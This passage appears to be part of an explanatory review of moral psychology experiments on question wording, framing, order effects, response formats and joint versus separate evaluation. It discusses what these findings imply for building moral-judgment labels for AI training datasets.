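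|---|---|---|
| Pardoning a young prisoner | 19.1 | 3.5 |
| Cheating to rescue a friend | 22.3 | 1.2 |
| Sex in exchange for a spouse's transplant | 6.7 | 4.4 |
| Crying baby | 9.3 | 7.9 |
| Hurting a disruptive child | 13.9 | 1.7 |
| Accepting an unfair offer | 0.9 | 2.5 |

Without the lists of pros and cons, none of the gaps was statistically significant. Three of them shrank sharply, which fits the theory. But the gap barely changed for the crying-baby dilemma, which had prompted the investigation. The choice of term may therefore matter for some dilemmas even when the reasons aren't spelled out. Still, this effect is probably weaker in a dataset of bare one-sentence cases than in one that lists pros and cons.

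### Different judgments, or one judgment reported differently?

According to Holleman, people hold the same attitude whether they are asked about forbidding or allowing something, but the wording changes how they report it. Alternatively, the terms may express different concepts, so that people who give different answers are answering different questions.

The case for different concepts is strongest for blame. In *Crime and punishment* (2008), the psychologist Fiery Cushman starts with two drunk drivers who lose control of their cars. One hits a tree and the other kills a girl. They seem to have acted equally wrongly, but in Massachusetts the first could expect a $250 fine and the second at least two and a half years in prison.

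Cushman wrote short scenarios that independently varied three things: whether the person believed the act would cause harm, whether the person wanted the harm, and whether the harm occurred. In one, Jenny welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding. Depending on the version, she does or doesn't expect the heat to burn her partner's hand, she does or doesn't want it to, and the partner either gets burned or lets go in time. Separate groups of 160 people rated how wrong the behaviour was, where it fell between permissible and forbidden, how much blame the person deserved, or how much punishment. The table shows how much of the variation in average ratings each factor explained.

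| Question | Belief | Desire | Actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Permissible or forbidden? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Judgments of wrongness and permissibility were almost identical, but actual harm mattered far more for blame and punishment than for either of these. Average ratings of wrongness and blame did not differ significantly, so a researcher who compared only the averages would have missed the difference in how much harm mattered.

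In a further experiment, when Jenny failed to burn her partner, the partner picked up another piece of hot metal and got burned anyway. People blamed a would-be attacker less if the victim came to harm by other means than if the victim escaped unhurt, but they judged the attempt almost equally wrong in both situations. This result is harder to explain as one judgment reported on two scales, because a shift in how people use the scale should affect both situations alike.

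Kupfer and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, accept that wrongness depends mainly on what a person intended and believed, but add that people may infer a worse state of mind from a worse outcome. Cushman's scenarios stated what Jenny believed and wanted, which left little room for such inferences. In a dataset of real incidents, where nobody knows what the person was thinking, outcomes could have a larger effect on judgments of wrongness than the 3% in Cushman's study.

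Malle goes further than Cushman and separates four classes of moral judgment. Evaluations, such as "bad", can be about anything, including accidents. Norm judgments, such as "permissible" or "forbidden", are mostly about what someone may do next. Wrongness judgments are about intentional acts already done, and take the person's reasons into account. Blame covers intentional and unintentional behaviour, and also depends on whether the person could have prevented the outcome. In one study Malle cites, how bad people rated a $1,000 theft depended on how close they were to the thief, who might be their mother or a stranger, but they rated it equally wrong.

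Cushman's results group "permissible" with "wrong", whereas Malle's classes separate them. Malle's main evidence is the runaway-train experiment. In one group, 65% said that diverting the train was permissible, so 35% should consider it wrong if the two judgments are opposites. In the group that learned what the person had decided, 49% called diverting it wrong. People mostly defended their answers about permissibility by pointing to consequences, but referred more to norms and states of mind when they explained their answers about wrongness.

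However, the difference could come from timing, because the first group judged an option and the second judged a decision already made. Malle regards this difference in timing as part of how people normally use the words, and suggests that studies which found no difference may have obscured it by asking only about past acts. Those studies also used graded scales, whereas people usually treat "permissible" as all or nothing. Cushman's permissibility question also asked about past acts on a graded scale, and the scale ran from "permissible" to "forbidden", so nobody could reject both. Malle calls for an experiment that varies the term, the timing and the response format separately, which would settle the matter.

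### Combining labels from different questions

Suppose a developer merges a dataset that asked "Is this permissible?" with one that asked "Is this wrong?", and counts every "not permissible" as "wrong". With equal numbers of labels from Malle's two groups, 42% of the merged labels for diverting the train would be "wrong", which doesn't match the result for either question.

If people hold the same judgment under both wordings but report it differently, the developer can correct for the difference. Some raters would label the same cases both ways, and the developer would estimate how far the answers shift. The cases should rank in the same order under both terms, as the countries did when Silber and colleagues added "freedom". Graded ratings suit this correction better than yes-or-no answers, because someone who answers "no" to "Is this permissible?" may condemn the act or merely hesitate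 to endorse it.

If the terms express different concepts, no fixed adjustment will work, because the size and even the direction of the correction would depend on the case. A model trained on merged wrongness and blame labels would learn a blend of the two and make errors mainly on accidents and failed attempts. It would still score well on ordinary intentional harms that succeed, which could be most of the test set.

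Whether the wording matters seems to depend on which terms are compared. The evidence gives little reason to separate "wrong" from "inappropriate" when the cases involve harm or dishonesty. Graded ratings of wrongness and permissibility look similar enough to combine after a check on shared cases, but yes-or-no judgments don't. Blame and punishment belong in separate columns, as do "should" and "obligatory". For manners and taboos, questions also need to match in whether they include the word "morally".

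None of these experiments retested people with the identical question, so they can't separate a new term's effect on individuals from the normal inconsistency in their answers. If a merged dataset doesn't record which question each rater answered, the term's effect also can't be separated from disagreement between raters. The 14-point gap in Malle's example would then look like a moral disagreement between two groups of raters, even though the only difference between them may have been the question they were asked.

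## Does describing the same case in other words change the verdict?

Rewording a case often changes people's verdicts, though usually by less than the most famous example suggests. In published experiments, describing an outcome as lives saved instead of lives lost shifts approval by about 20 percentage points on a case that would otherwise divide people evenly. Adjusting for unpublished studies reduces the estimate to about 10 points. Researchers know much less about how many individuals change their verdict.

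Psychologists call a change in verdict a framing effect when the question and the facts of the case stay the same, but the description changes or the case appears after a different one.

### Two hundred saved or four hundred dead

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the famous example in 1981. A disease is about to reach the United States, where experts expect it to kill 600 people, and participants say which of two programmes they favour. One group read the first row of this table and another group read the second:

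| Description | Certain option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody |
| Lives lost | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance of no deaths, 2/3 chance of 600 deaths |

The two certain options have the same outcome, because if 200 of the 600 people live, the other 400 die. The gambles also match, because each gives a one-third probability that everybody lives and a two-thirds probability that everybody dies. Anyone who favours the certain option in one version should therefore favour it in the other. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) recount in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* that 72% favoured it when they read about people being saved, but only 22% did when they read about people dying.

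The descriptions are equivalent only if people read them as intended. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, so a reader could suppose that some of them might survive too. "400 people will die" makes that seem less likely. McDonald and colleagues acknowledge that critics raise this kind of objection, and reply that it needs checking case by case. Where the critics are right, the two groups are judging slightly different cases, and a fuller description should shrink the effect.

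### How large is the average effect?

McDonald and colleagues pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants, all comparing a positive description with a negative one. When separate groups read the two versions, their average answers differed by 0.50 standard deviations. If a yes-or-no verdict would otherwise split people evenly, a difference of that size means roughly 60% approve after reading one version and 40% after reading the other.

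The results varied far more between experiments than chance would explain. Based on the researchers' estimate of that variation, the true effect in a given experiment could be anywhere from about zero to more than one standard deviation.

The average is also probably too high. Small studies reported larger effects than big ones, and many results were right at the threshold for statistical significance, which suggests that weaker results went unpublished. When the researchers added 93 hypothetical missing results to balance the data, the average fell to 0.22, or roughly 55% approval against 45%. This correction is rough, because small studies can differ from large ones for other reasons.

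A bigger limitation is that the average comes mostly from one puzzle. Of the 243 effect sizes that the researchers sorted by scenario, 116 came from the original disease problem and 91 from modified versions of it. Only 36 came from other scenarios. The disease problem also measures which programme people favour, although the researchers' criteria excluded studies that measured only preferences. The effect was about as large when no lives were at stake (0.43, compared with 0.51), but that comparison is based on only 25 effect sizes.

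The evidence on the runaway train is mixed. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) found that using the word "kill" or "save" strongly influenced people's answers. People agreed more readily with diverting the train when told it would save the five than when told it would kill the one. But *Reliability of Moral Decision Making*, which tested framing on the same dilemma with 1,040 participants, found no significant difference in their choices. This result fits the corrected average better than the published one.

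### Which case comes first

Raters usually label cases in batches, so each verdict may depend on what they have just read. *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2014) collects experiments on this. In one, Nick sells a car that he knows may soon break down, and lies to the buyer about the defect. Participants rated the lie three times, with the buyer as a stranger, an acquaintance and a friend. When the stranger came first, 88% rated lying to the friend as worse than lying to the stranger, compared with 66% when the friend came first.

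The order in which people judge cases can change their verdict on one case but not another. In another experiment in the collection, 94% found it acceptable to divert the train if they judged that case first, but only 78% did if they had already judged pushing a man off a footbridge. Approval of pushing the man was nearly the same in both orders, at 46% and 48%. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order effects in moral judgment*, found a similar pattern with five train dilemmas. The share who said that the person shouldn't divert the train was 32% when the most agreeable case came first and 68% when the least agreeable came first, while answers about the footbridge hardly changed. Only 25 people judged the cases in each order, so the exact size of the difference is doubtful. Petrinovich and O'Neill found that order affected answers to one series of dilemmas but had no major effect on two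 others.

A retest can miss order effects completely. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, who found that 14% of verdicts reversed after about a week, showed each participant the dilemmas in the same order both times. If the footbridge dilemma made someone judge the next case more harshly in the first session, it could do so again in the second, and the two harsh verdicts would count as consistent.

Using expert raters may not solve the problem either. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found that professional philosophers were as susceptible to framing and order effects as other academics. Making them wait before answering didn't reduce these effects, and neither did expertise on the specific issues.

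### How many people change sides?

All the percentages so far compare separate groups, so switches in opposite directions cancel out.

Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich asked participants whether a traveller is morally obliged to shoot one captive to save the others, describing the traveller as either "you" or a man called Jim. Among people without philosophical training, 19% said that "you" must shoot and 53% said that Jim must. Philosophers showed the opposite pattern, with 36% for "you" and 9% for Jim. In a pool with equal numbers from each group, the figures would be 27.5% and 31%, a gap of only 3.5 points. Yet at least 34% of the non-philosophers and 27% of the philosophers would have answered differently if the traveller had been described the other way.

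Demaree-Cotton doubts that a case about "you" is the same as a case about "Jim", because people know things about their own motives and abilities that they don't know about Jim's. That's a reasonable objection to calling the shifts a framing effect, but the arithmetic is the same whatever caused them.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, tested four kinds of framing effect on the same people and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. They also say that all earlier experiments on moral framing used separate groups. That looks too sweeping, since the meta-analysis, which Sinnott-Armstrong co-wrote, includes 19 articles in which the same people saw both versions. The average effect in those articles was 0.67. This figure is the average change divided by how much people's changes varied, so it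 is on a different scale from the 0.50 for separate groups and the two can't be compared. It also doesn't show how often people reversed their verdicts.

Even a count of reversals needs something to compare it with, because some people would have changed their answer anyway. Suppose that everyone has a 60% chance of approving when the description mentions saving, and a 40% chance when it mentions killing. If each answer is independent of the last, people who read both versions give different verdicts 52% of the time:

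(0.6 × 0.6) + (0.4 × 0.4) = 0.52

That sounds like a powerful framing effect. But people who read the "saving" version twice would also give different verdicts 48% of the time:

(0.6 × 0.4) + (0.4 × 0.6) = 0.48

So the new description adds only four points to the inconsistency that was already there.

Now suppose that a fifth of people always approve when the case is worded as saving and always disapprove when it is worded as killing, while everyone else's verdict never changes. The group gap is still 20 points, but 20% of people switch between versions and nobody switches when retested with the same wording. Researchers can distinguish this situation from the previous one only by retesting people with the same wording.

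### Do framing effects make moral judgments unreliable?

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong thinks that rewording a case can change the verdict, and he uses this to argue against moral intuitionism, the view that some moral judgments are justified without any supporting argument. In Demaree-Cotton's account of his reasoning, judgments subject to framing effects are unreliable because the description changes the verdict without changing the truth. Framing effects occur in many circumstances, and we ought to know that they do. Judgments formed in circumstances where we ought to know they are unreliable need support from other beliefs, so intuition alone isn't enough to justify them.

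Demaree-Cotton accepts the first step but says that the second is too strong. An effect that changes one verdict in fifty is still a framing effect, but hardly anybody would reject the other forty-nine verdicts because of it. The effect matters only if the description is likely enough to determine a given person's verdict. She estimated that likelihood by subtracting one group's percentage from the other's. Across 30 statistically significant effects, the average gap was about 20 points, so she concluded that about 80% of verdicts would have stayed the same. Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested that a belief with a 45% chance of error isn't justified, but Demaree-Cotton thinks 80% stability is probably good enough.

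Her correction to the argument is right, but a 20-point gap shows that at most 80% of verdicts would stay the same, not exactly 80%. She assumes that nobody moves against the general trend, but many people apparently did in the experiment about Jim. McDonald and colleagues make the related criticism that a gap between groups isn't the chance that the description determined a randomly chosen person's verdict.

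Her figure is also weak evidence about rewording, because four of the 30 effects came from swapping "you" for Jim or John and the rest came from changing the order of cases. She left out the disease problem and the experiment by Petrinovich and O'Neill because they asked people what they would choose or do instead of asking for a moral evaluation.

The retest results allow a rough check on both sides. Suppose that framing really does change 20% of verdicts, and that the other 80% reverse at the rate of 14% found when the description stays the same:

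0.20 + (0.80 × 0.14) = 0.31

About 69% of verdicts would then stay the same when the case is reworded. When two verdicts on the same case conflict, at least one must be wrong, so at least 16% of all the verdicts would be errors. That's well below Sinnott-Armstrong's 45%, but the true figure could be much higher, because people may switch in opposite directions and a consistent verdict can still be wrong. On present evidence, he hasn't shown that moral judgments in general are too unreliable to trust, nor has she shown that they are reliable enough.

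Different purposes may also require different standards of reliability. McDonald and colleagues point out that an error rate that is acceptable when mistakes are harmless can be unacceptable when they cause harm. Demaree-Cotton expects framing to matter less for everyday moral issues, because research outside ethics has found weaker framing effects where people hold strong attitudes. This is plausible, but experiments on strange dilemmas can't confirm it.

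### Stealing, taking and boosting

Loaded verbs can change what people do as well as what they say. In *The power of moral words*, Capraro and Vanzo (2019) asked 567 Americans to either keep all of 50 cents or let a stranger have it all. The payoffs were the same for everyone, but one word in the instructions varied. Some participants could "steal" from the other person or not steal, while others could "take", "demand", "give", "donate" or "boost", or decline to.

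With the word "steal", 29.5% of people let the stranger have the money, compared with 5% with "boost". "Steal" made people significantly more generous than any of the other five words, but most of the differences among those five could be due to chance. The order of the two options made no difference.

A separate group of 221 people then rated how right or wrong each action was. The larger the gap between their ratings of the generous and selfish options under a given word, the more often people in the first experiment had chosen the generous option. This suggests that the wording changed people's moral view of the choice and that their behaviour followed, but the comparison covers only six words.

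It's less clear that the six descriptions are equivalent. The payoffs match, but "steal" implies that the money already belongs to the stranger, and "boost" doesn't. The same problem would arise with the shopper who was given too much change. Rewriting "she kept the extra ten pounds" as "she stole ten pounds from the shop" would add an accusation. If Ruth calls the second version wrong, she may simply be accepting the writer's judgment.

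This matters to a developer who rewrites the cases in a test set but keeps the old labels. If the new wording lowers approval by 10 points, most raters will still approve of a case that had 90% approval, but not of one that had 55%. A model that judges the second case as most people now would is then marked wrong.

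## Do yes-or-no answers, graded ratings and an option to skip give the same verdict?

The three formats usually give the same verdict when a case is clear. When people are nearly undecided, the format can determine which label ends up in the dataset, even if the case and the question stay the same.

*Hunger Bias or Gut Instinct?*, a study of whether hunger affects judgments of harm, uses a typical seven-point scale, where 1 means completely unacceptable, 4 means neither acceptable nor unacceptable, and 7 means completely acceptable. Suppose people could choose any point along this scale, and Ruth rates keeping the extra ten pounds at 3.9, her brother at 4.1 and her neighbour at 7. If they then had to answer yes or no to "Was it acceptable?" according to which side of 4 they were on, Ruth would say no and the other two would say yes. Her brother would get the same label as the neighbour, who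 is 2.9 points away from him, and the opposite label from Ruth, who is 0.2 points away.

With whole-number ratings, Ruth and her brother would both click 4 and the neighbour would click 7, which describes the three of them much better.

The yes-or-no format also turns small shifts in a person's position into full reversals. Suppose a person's position varies between occasions, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a point. The table shows how often two yes-or-no answers from that person would conflict.

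| Usual position | Chance that two answers conflict |
|---|---|
| 4.1 | 49% |
| 4.5 | 27% |
| 5 | 4% |
| 6 | Less than 0.01% |

Occasion noise moves the position by the same amount in every row, a little over half a point on average. But at 4.1 the label is almost equally likely to be yes or no, while at 6 it almost never changes. A graded rating would show that Ruth's brother had barely moved, whereas a yes-or-no label would show only that he had switched sides.

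### Where does "yes" begin?

A developer can turn graded ratings into yes-or-no labels later, but has to choose the lowest rating that counts as yes. In *On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality*, participants rated scenarios from 0 ("not immoral at all") to 6 ("extremely immoral"), and the researchers counted any rating above 0 as a yes. The twelve scenarios they had chosen as immoral averaged 4.5, and 99% of the ratings counted as yes. The ten they had chosen as harmless averaged 0.3, and 4% of the ratings counted as yes. For cases this clear, almost any cutoff would give similar labels.

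Where the developer cuts the scale matters more for mild wrongs. This scale has seven options, like the acceptability scale, but its middle isn't neutral. Someone who rates the shopper 2 out of 6 thinks she did something slightly immoral. If the developer cuts the scale in the middle, as would be right for the acceptability scale, that rating becomes "not immoral".

Some researchers leave out the neutral option on purpose. *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas* uses a six-point scale instead of yes or no to capture nuance, with an even number of points so that people have to take a stance. This assumes that people who would choose the midpoint lean one way but are avoiding saying so.

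*Scale Effects in Moral Relevance Assessment* (2017) gives a reason to doubt that removing the midpoint is harmless. Its experiments studied scales on which people compare two options and say whether the difference between them matters morally. According to the paper, whether the number of response options is odd or even changes what the question presupposes. For example, a seven-point scale might run from "lying to a friend is much worse" to "lying to a stranger is much worse", with a midpoint for people who think the two lies are equally bad. With six points, every answer implies that one lie is worse, so a person may reasonably conclude that there is supposed to be a difference and look for one.

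In the experiments, changing the number of options could change people's judgments qualitatively, and the results ruled out several explanations based on simple measurement distortion. The paper concludes that people construct their expressed moral judgments on the spot, and that these judgments needn't reflect stable commitments. That may be true, but the effect of the midpoint is weak evidence for it. A person could firmly believe that two lies are almost equally bad, choose the midpoint when there is one, and pick the slightly worse lie when there isn't.

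### The same statements in two formats

The most direct comparison of binary and graded answers is *Paradigm constraints on moral decision-making dynamics* (Gautheron, Quinton and colleagues, 2023). It used 60 moral statements, on matters such as whether violence can be justified, each in a positive and a negative version. French students answered all of them in both formats. In the binary format they could click only "strongly disagree" or "strongly agree", at opposite sides of the screen. In the continuous format they could click anywhere in between.

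In the first study, which had 103 students, 44% of the continuous answers fell in the middle region, which the binary format didn't offer. In the second, which had 65 students, 52% did. The researchers then converted each continuous answer to "agree" or "disagree", depending on which side of the centre it was. The converted answer conflicted with the same student's binary answer 15% of the time in the first study and 17% in the second.

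People who gave extreme answers on the continuous scale switched 11% of the time in the first study and 12% in the second. They would almost never have switched if small shifts around the midpoint were the only cause. The overall rates were 15% and 17%, so the more moderate answers must have switched about 20% to 22% of the time. Moderate answers were therefore roughly twice as likely to change, as one would expect, but many of the conflicting answers were at opposite ends of the scale.

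Gautheron and colleagues take these conflicts as a sign that the format can swing moral decisions, but their design can't establish that because nobody answered the same statement twice in the same format. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found 14% reversals after a week even without changing the format. The students were also under time pressure, and in the first study they answered in 4.6 seconds on average, including reading time. Misreading a negative statement as a positive one would produce the kind of leap that the researchers found.

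Gautheron and colleagues were more interested in how people reach an answer, so they recorded participants' mouse movements. In the second study, the cursor moved away from the centre sooner and further in the binary format, even when they compared only answers that ended at the extremes. They suggest that having just two options shapes the decision from an early stage, and doesn't only make people round off a view they have already formed. The differences were small, though, and could also arise because people who know they can't stop in the middle have a reason to leave it early, whatever they think about violence.

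In the first study, students who did the binary block first gave more extreme answers overall than those who started with the continuous scale. The second study, which mixed the two formats at random, showed no reliable order effect. In practice, raters who answer a block of yes-or-no questions first may then keep to the ends of a graded scale.

### A prank as bad as a war crime

The same number on a graded rating scale can mean different things in different contexts. Chituc, Crockett and Scholl (2026), in *How to show that a cruel prank is worse than a war crime*, ran nine experiments in which people rated a humiliating prank and a war crime involving murder. On ordinary rating scales, the prank could be rated as immoral as the war crime, or worse.

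Presumably none of the participants believed this. In a summary of the work, Chituc (2025) gives the example of someone with a small house and a big dog. Nobody would conclude that the dog is larger than the house, because "big" means big for a dog. Similarly, a person who reads only about the prank may rate it as very immoral for a prank, while a person who reads only about the war crime may compare it with other atrocities. The ordinary scales did separate the two acts when the same people saw both.

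The absurd result disappeared when the researchers used magnitude estimation, a method from the study of how people perceive things like loudness and brightness. Participants judge each act against a fixed benchmark. If stealing a bicycle counts as 10, an act twice as bad gets 20 and one half as bad gets 5. The scale has no upper limit, so Ruth could give the shopper a 2 and a massacre 50,000. With this method, people rated the war crime as worse whether they judged the acts together or separately.

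Chituc and colleagues also applied magnitude estimation to a recent study of moral luck, the question of whether people deserve more blame when things turn out badly by chance, as with Cushman's two drunk drivers. The results supported essentially the opposite conclusion from ordinary ratings. Switching the scale could therefore also reverse a comparison between two groups of raters.

Raters in a labelling project see many cases, so they have more context than someone who reads about a single prank, but that context depends on the batch. A stolen wallet may get a 6 out of 7 from a rater whose batch is full of queue-jumping and white lies, and a 3 from one whose batch is full of torture and murder. A developer who pools the two ratings would wrongly conclude that the raters disagree about theft. Mixing the cases at random across raters reduces this problem within a dataset, but doesn't make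 a 6 in one dataset equal to a 6 in another. A yes-or-no question largely avoids the problem for the prank and the war crime, since people would surely call both wrong, but it does so by not recording how wrong they are.

Some evidence suggests that people sense moral severity as a quantity. In *Moral severity is represented as a domain general magnitude*, participants saw every pairing of 20 violations and decided which of the two was more severe. Their response times depended on how far apart the violations were in severity, as they do when people compare other magnitudes. This makes it reasonable to ask for numbers, although people can know which of two acts is worse without knowing whether it is three times worse.

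Raters also have to agree on how serious the benchmark is. A rater who hardly minds bicycle theft will give everything else a higher number, so this one difference of opinion affects all of that person's labels.

Using several benchmarks makes the ratings less dependent on any one of them. Participants in *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains* rated wrongness from 0 to 100 on a scale marked with six crimes, including a noise disturbance at 1, an assault with a lead pipe at 10, a fatal stabbing at 35 and a bomb that kills 20 people at 70. Ruth could place the shopper somewhere between the noise and the lead pipe, and another rater would know roughly what she meant. But she would have to accept the researchers' moral judgments about the crimes. Someone who thinks that killing 20 people is more than twice as bad as killing one couldn't express that on this scale.

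### What does an option to skip add?

A person who clicks "neither" may think an act is morally neutral or feel strongly pulled both ways. An option to skip is meant for people who can't decide. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer (2026), in *Norm conflicts and morality*, tested a skip option with dilemmas about sacrificing one person. In half of them, the sacrifice would save five others, so the rule against killing conflicted with the aim of producing the best outcome. In the other half, the benefit was trivial, such as sparing people mild discomfort, so both considerations counted against the sacrifice.

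The researchers analysed the answers with the Conflict model, which estimates how people arrived at them. It extends the earlier CNI model, in which a judgment depends on consequences (C), on norms (N) or, if neither determines it, on a general bias towards inaction (I). In the CNI model, consequences always decide the judgment when both apply, so the model can't represent people who are torn between the two. The CNIS model adds the option to skip (S), and the Conflict model also allows for people noticing a conflict.

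Suppose 1,000 people judge a dilemma in which the two considerations conflict. With invented but convenient numbers, the model works like this:

1. Half of them, 500 people, notice the conflict.
2. Of these, 80% resolve it. If consequences have a strength of 0.4 and norms 0.5, they win in that proportion, so about 178 people follow the consequences and 222 follow the rule. The other 100 can't resolve the conflict, and skip.
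3. Among the 500 who don't notice a conflict, consequences decide the matter for 40%, or 200 people. Norms decide it for half of the remaining 300.
4. That leaves 150 people with nothing to go on. A tenth of them skip, and 135 guess, with whatever bias they have towards doing nothing.

In total, 115 people skip. Writing Con for the chance of noticing a conflict and Res for the chance of resolving it, the calculation is:

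chance of skipping = Con × (1 − Res) + (1 − Con) × (1 − C) × (1 − N) × S

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.115

When the considerations agree, there is no conflict to notice, so everyone goes through the last two steps. With the same numbers, only 30 people in 1,000 would skip. The older model can't produce this difference in skipping without changing the strength of the consequences or norms.

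How often people skip depends heavily on what they are told about skipping. In an experiment with 1,013 participants, Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer told one group that it was better to answer than to skip, and that at most 10% of responses to a typical difficult case were skips. They told the other group that it was better to skip than to answer mistakenly, and that at least 25% of responses to such a case were skips. On the conflicting dilemmas, the estimated skip rate was 2% in the first group and 13% in the second. On the other dilemmas, the instructions changed the rate by only about one percentage point. In both groups, people were more likely to skip the more torn they said they felt.

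In a further experiment with 605 participants, 297 had to choose between action and inaction, while 308 could also skip when undecided. After each dilemma, everyone rated how torn and how confident they felt. When people skipped a conflicting dilemma, they were usually more torn than confident. When they skipped one without a conflict, they tended to do it quickly, which looks more like lack of effort. Recording response times could therefore help dataset builders distinguish indecision from lack of effort.

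The option to skip also changed how confident the remaining answers were. On the conflicting dilemmas, people who had only two options and chose action were torn about as often as they were confident. Among people who could skip, confident choices of action outnumbered torn ones by 12 percentage points. For inaction, confident choices led by 17 points without the option to skip and by 27 with it. The most likely reason is that some of the most torn people skipped, which would raise the share of confident answers even if nobody became more confident.

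### How many verdicts are forced?

The experiment doesn't show how many people answered only because they had to, but the skip rates from the experiment on instructions give a rough estimate, since it used the same dilemmas and recruited people in the same way. By that estimate, when everyone has to answer, people who would have skipped supply between one in fifty and one in eight of the verdicts on conflicting dilemmas, depending on how readily they would have used the option.

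The models give an estimate at the high end of this range. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer attribute 38% of the answers in the two-option format to bias, compared with 30% of the action and inaction answers in the three-option format. If the whole difference comes from people who would have skipped, and their answers always come from bias, they account for about 11% of the forced verdicts (0.08 / 0.70). That is probably too high, because it covers all the dilemmas, including the ones that people rarely skip. The two percentages also come from different models, and the two-option model failed to reproduce how often people chose action and inaction, so part of the gap may reflect a bad model rather than the format.

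Even a small number of forced verdicts can decide a majority label. Suppose that 45 out of 100 raters think an act is wrong, 42 think it isn't, and 13 are torn but lean slightly towards "not wrong". If those 13 skip the question, the majority label is "wrong", by 45 to 42, whereas if they have to answer, it is "not wrong", by 55 to 45. Neither result is a mistake, but if a dataset includes only the majority label, its users can't tell that the label depended on the response format.

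### Which format suits which labels?

Yes-or-no answers are good enough for clear cases, and they are quick to collect. Graded ratings with a labelled midpoint are safer for contested cases because they show how much two raters disagree. Developers can also convert ratings to yes-or-no answers later, but they can't do the reverse. If the labels have to rank the severity of acts across different batches or datasets, the ratings need benchmarks.

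An option to skip makes most sense when the aim is to find cases that shouldn't be given a single correct answer in a test set. The developer needs to keep the skips, because discarding them removes the least certain raters from the most doubtful cases and makes raters seem to agree more than they do. The instructions also need to stay the same throughout, because a difference of a couple of sentences moved the skip rate from 2% to 13%.

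These recommendations rest mostly on what each format can record, and much less on evidence about which one people answer most consistently. The retests with dilemmas and kidney patients can't show which format is most consistent, because they used different cases as well as different formats. The experiments on magnitude estimation and skipping compared formats but didn't test whether people would give the same answers again. A direct test would randomly assign each person to one format, show them the same moral cases a week apart, and count how many people reverse their verdict on each case.

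## Do people judge two acts differently side by side than one at a time?

People often judge two acts differently side by side than one at a time. Sometimes they rate one option higher when they see each alone but prefer the other when they see both. Psychologists call this a preference reversal between joint evaluation, in which a person judges two options side by side, and separate evaluation, in which each person judges only one. This matters for labels because most questions about right and wrong present a single case, whereas developers often train AI assistants on raters' choices between two answers.

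### Why a second option changes the verdict

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the bigger one, but when each student saw only one, the smaller, undamaged one got higher offers. The difference between the two groups who saw only one dictionary could be due to chance, but the change in relative offers between seeing both and seeing one was highly significant.

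Hsee attributes such reversals to features that are hard to evaluate alone. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can tell that a torn cover is a defect. The number of entries therefore has little effect on their judgment until they have another dictionary to compare it with. This account predicts that when preferences reverse, seeing both options helps the one that is better on the hard-to-judge feature.

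Comparison doesn't always reverse a preference. *Choice Bracketing revisited*, which repeated a study by Hsee involving two job candidates, found a clear preference when each person saw only one candidate and no reliable preference when people saw both.

The same could happen with wrongs. Suppose factory A spills 300 litres of solvent into a river and lies to the inspectors, while factory B spills 3,000 litres and reports it at once. Most raters don't know whether 300 litres is a lot, but they know what they think of lying. The table gives invented ratings from 0 (fine) to 10 (terrible), with spill size and honesty counting equally.

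| | Spill | Conduct afterwards | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory A, alone | 5 | 8 | 6.5 |
| Factory B, alone | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Factory A, next to B | 3 | 8 | 5.5 |
| Factory B, next to A | 10 | 2 | 6 |

Raters can now tell the two spills apart, which is enough for them to judge B the worse offender. Their views about lying, and about how much it matters compared with pollution, have not changed.

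### One switch saves five, the other saves three

In *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, Barak-Corren, Bazerman and colleagues (2017) tested this with two versions of the runaway train dilemma. In the first, flipping a switch drops a man through a trap door into the train's path, which kills him and saves five workers. In the second, flipping a switch diverts the train to a side track, where it kills one worker and saves three. They randomly assigned 300 people to read the first case, the second, or a combined case in which both emergencies happen at once and there is time to flip only one switch. Everyone answered "What would you do?"

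| Case | Drop the man | Divert the train | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping only | 41% | – | 59% |
| Diverting only | – | 75.5% | 24.5% |
| Both at once | 45% | 18.1% | 37.2% |

Diverting was much the more popular act when people saw one case, and the least popular choice when they saw both.

Some of that fall could happen without anyone being inconsistent. A person who would flip either switch has a good reason to pick the one that saves five. But if the three groups were alike, at least 34.5% of people (75.5 minus 41) would divert the train and refuse to drop the man when judging each case alone. These people should choose diverting when both switches are available, but only 18.1% chose it, so at least 16% of people would have given inconsistent answers. In a second experiment, the same calculation gives 23% for people who said what they would do and 16% for people who said what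 they should do. The groups were small, so these figures are rough.

A third experiment left out the option of doing nothing. People who saw only one case rated diverting as more moral than dropping (6.0 versus 5.0 on a ten-point scale). People who saw both rated dropping as more moral, but only by 0.45 points on a scale from −5 to 5. This is a true reversal, though a small one. The researchers changed the response scale as well as the number of cases, so either change could have contributed.

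Barak-Corren and colleagues think that people who face both cases look for a principle they can put into words. "Save the most lives" favours dropping the man, and "do no harm" favours doing nothing. Diverting the train is the best choice only if one may cause a death as a side effect but not as a means, and few people can state that subtler principle. Hsee's explanation is just that comparison makes a number easier to judge. Both explanations could apply here, since dropping the man also saved more people.

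Medical cases fit Hsee's account more directly. In *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, Lemli and Landy (2025) asked people how ethical it was to fund cancer programmes, some of which saved more patients while others spared patients more suffering. People gave survival more weight when they saw two programmes together than when they saw them one after the other. Lemli and Landy also describe earlier work by Erlandsson, in which people rated aid programmes about equally when they saw them one at a time, however many lives the programmes saved, but favoured the more effective ones when they saw them in pairs.

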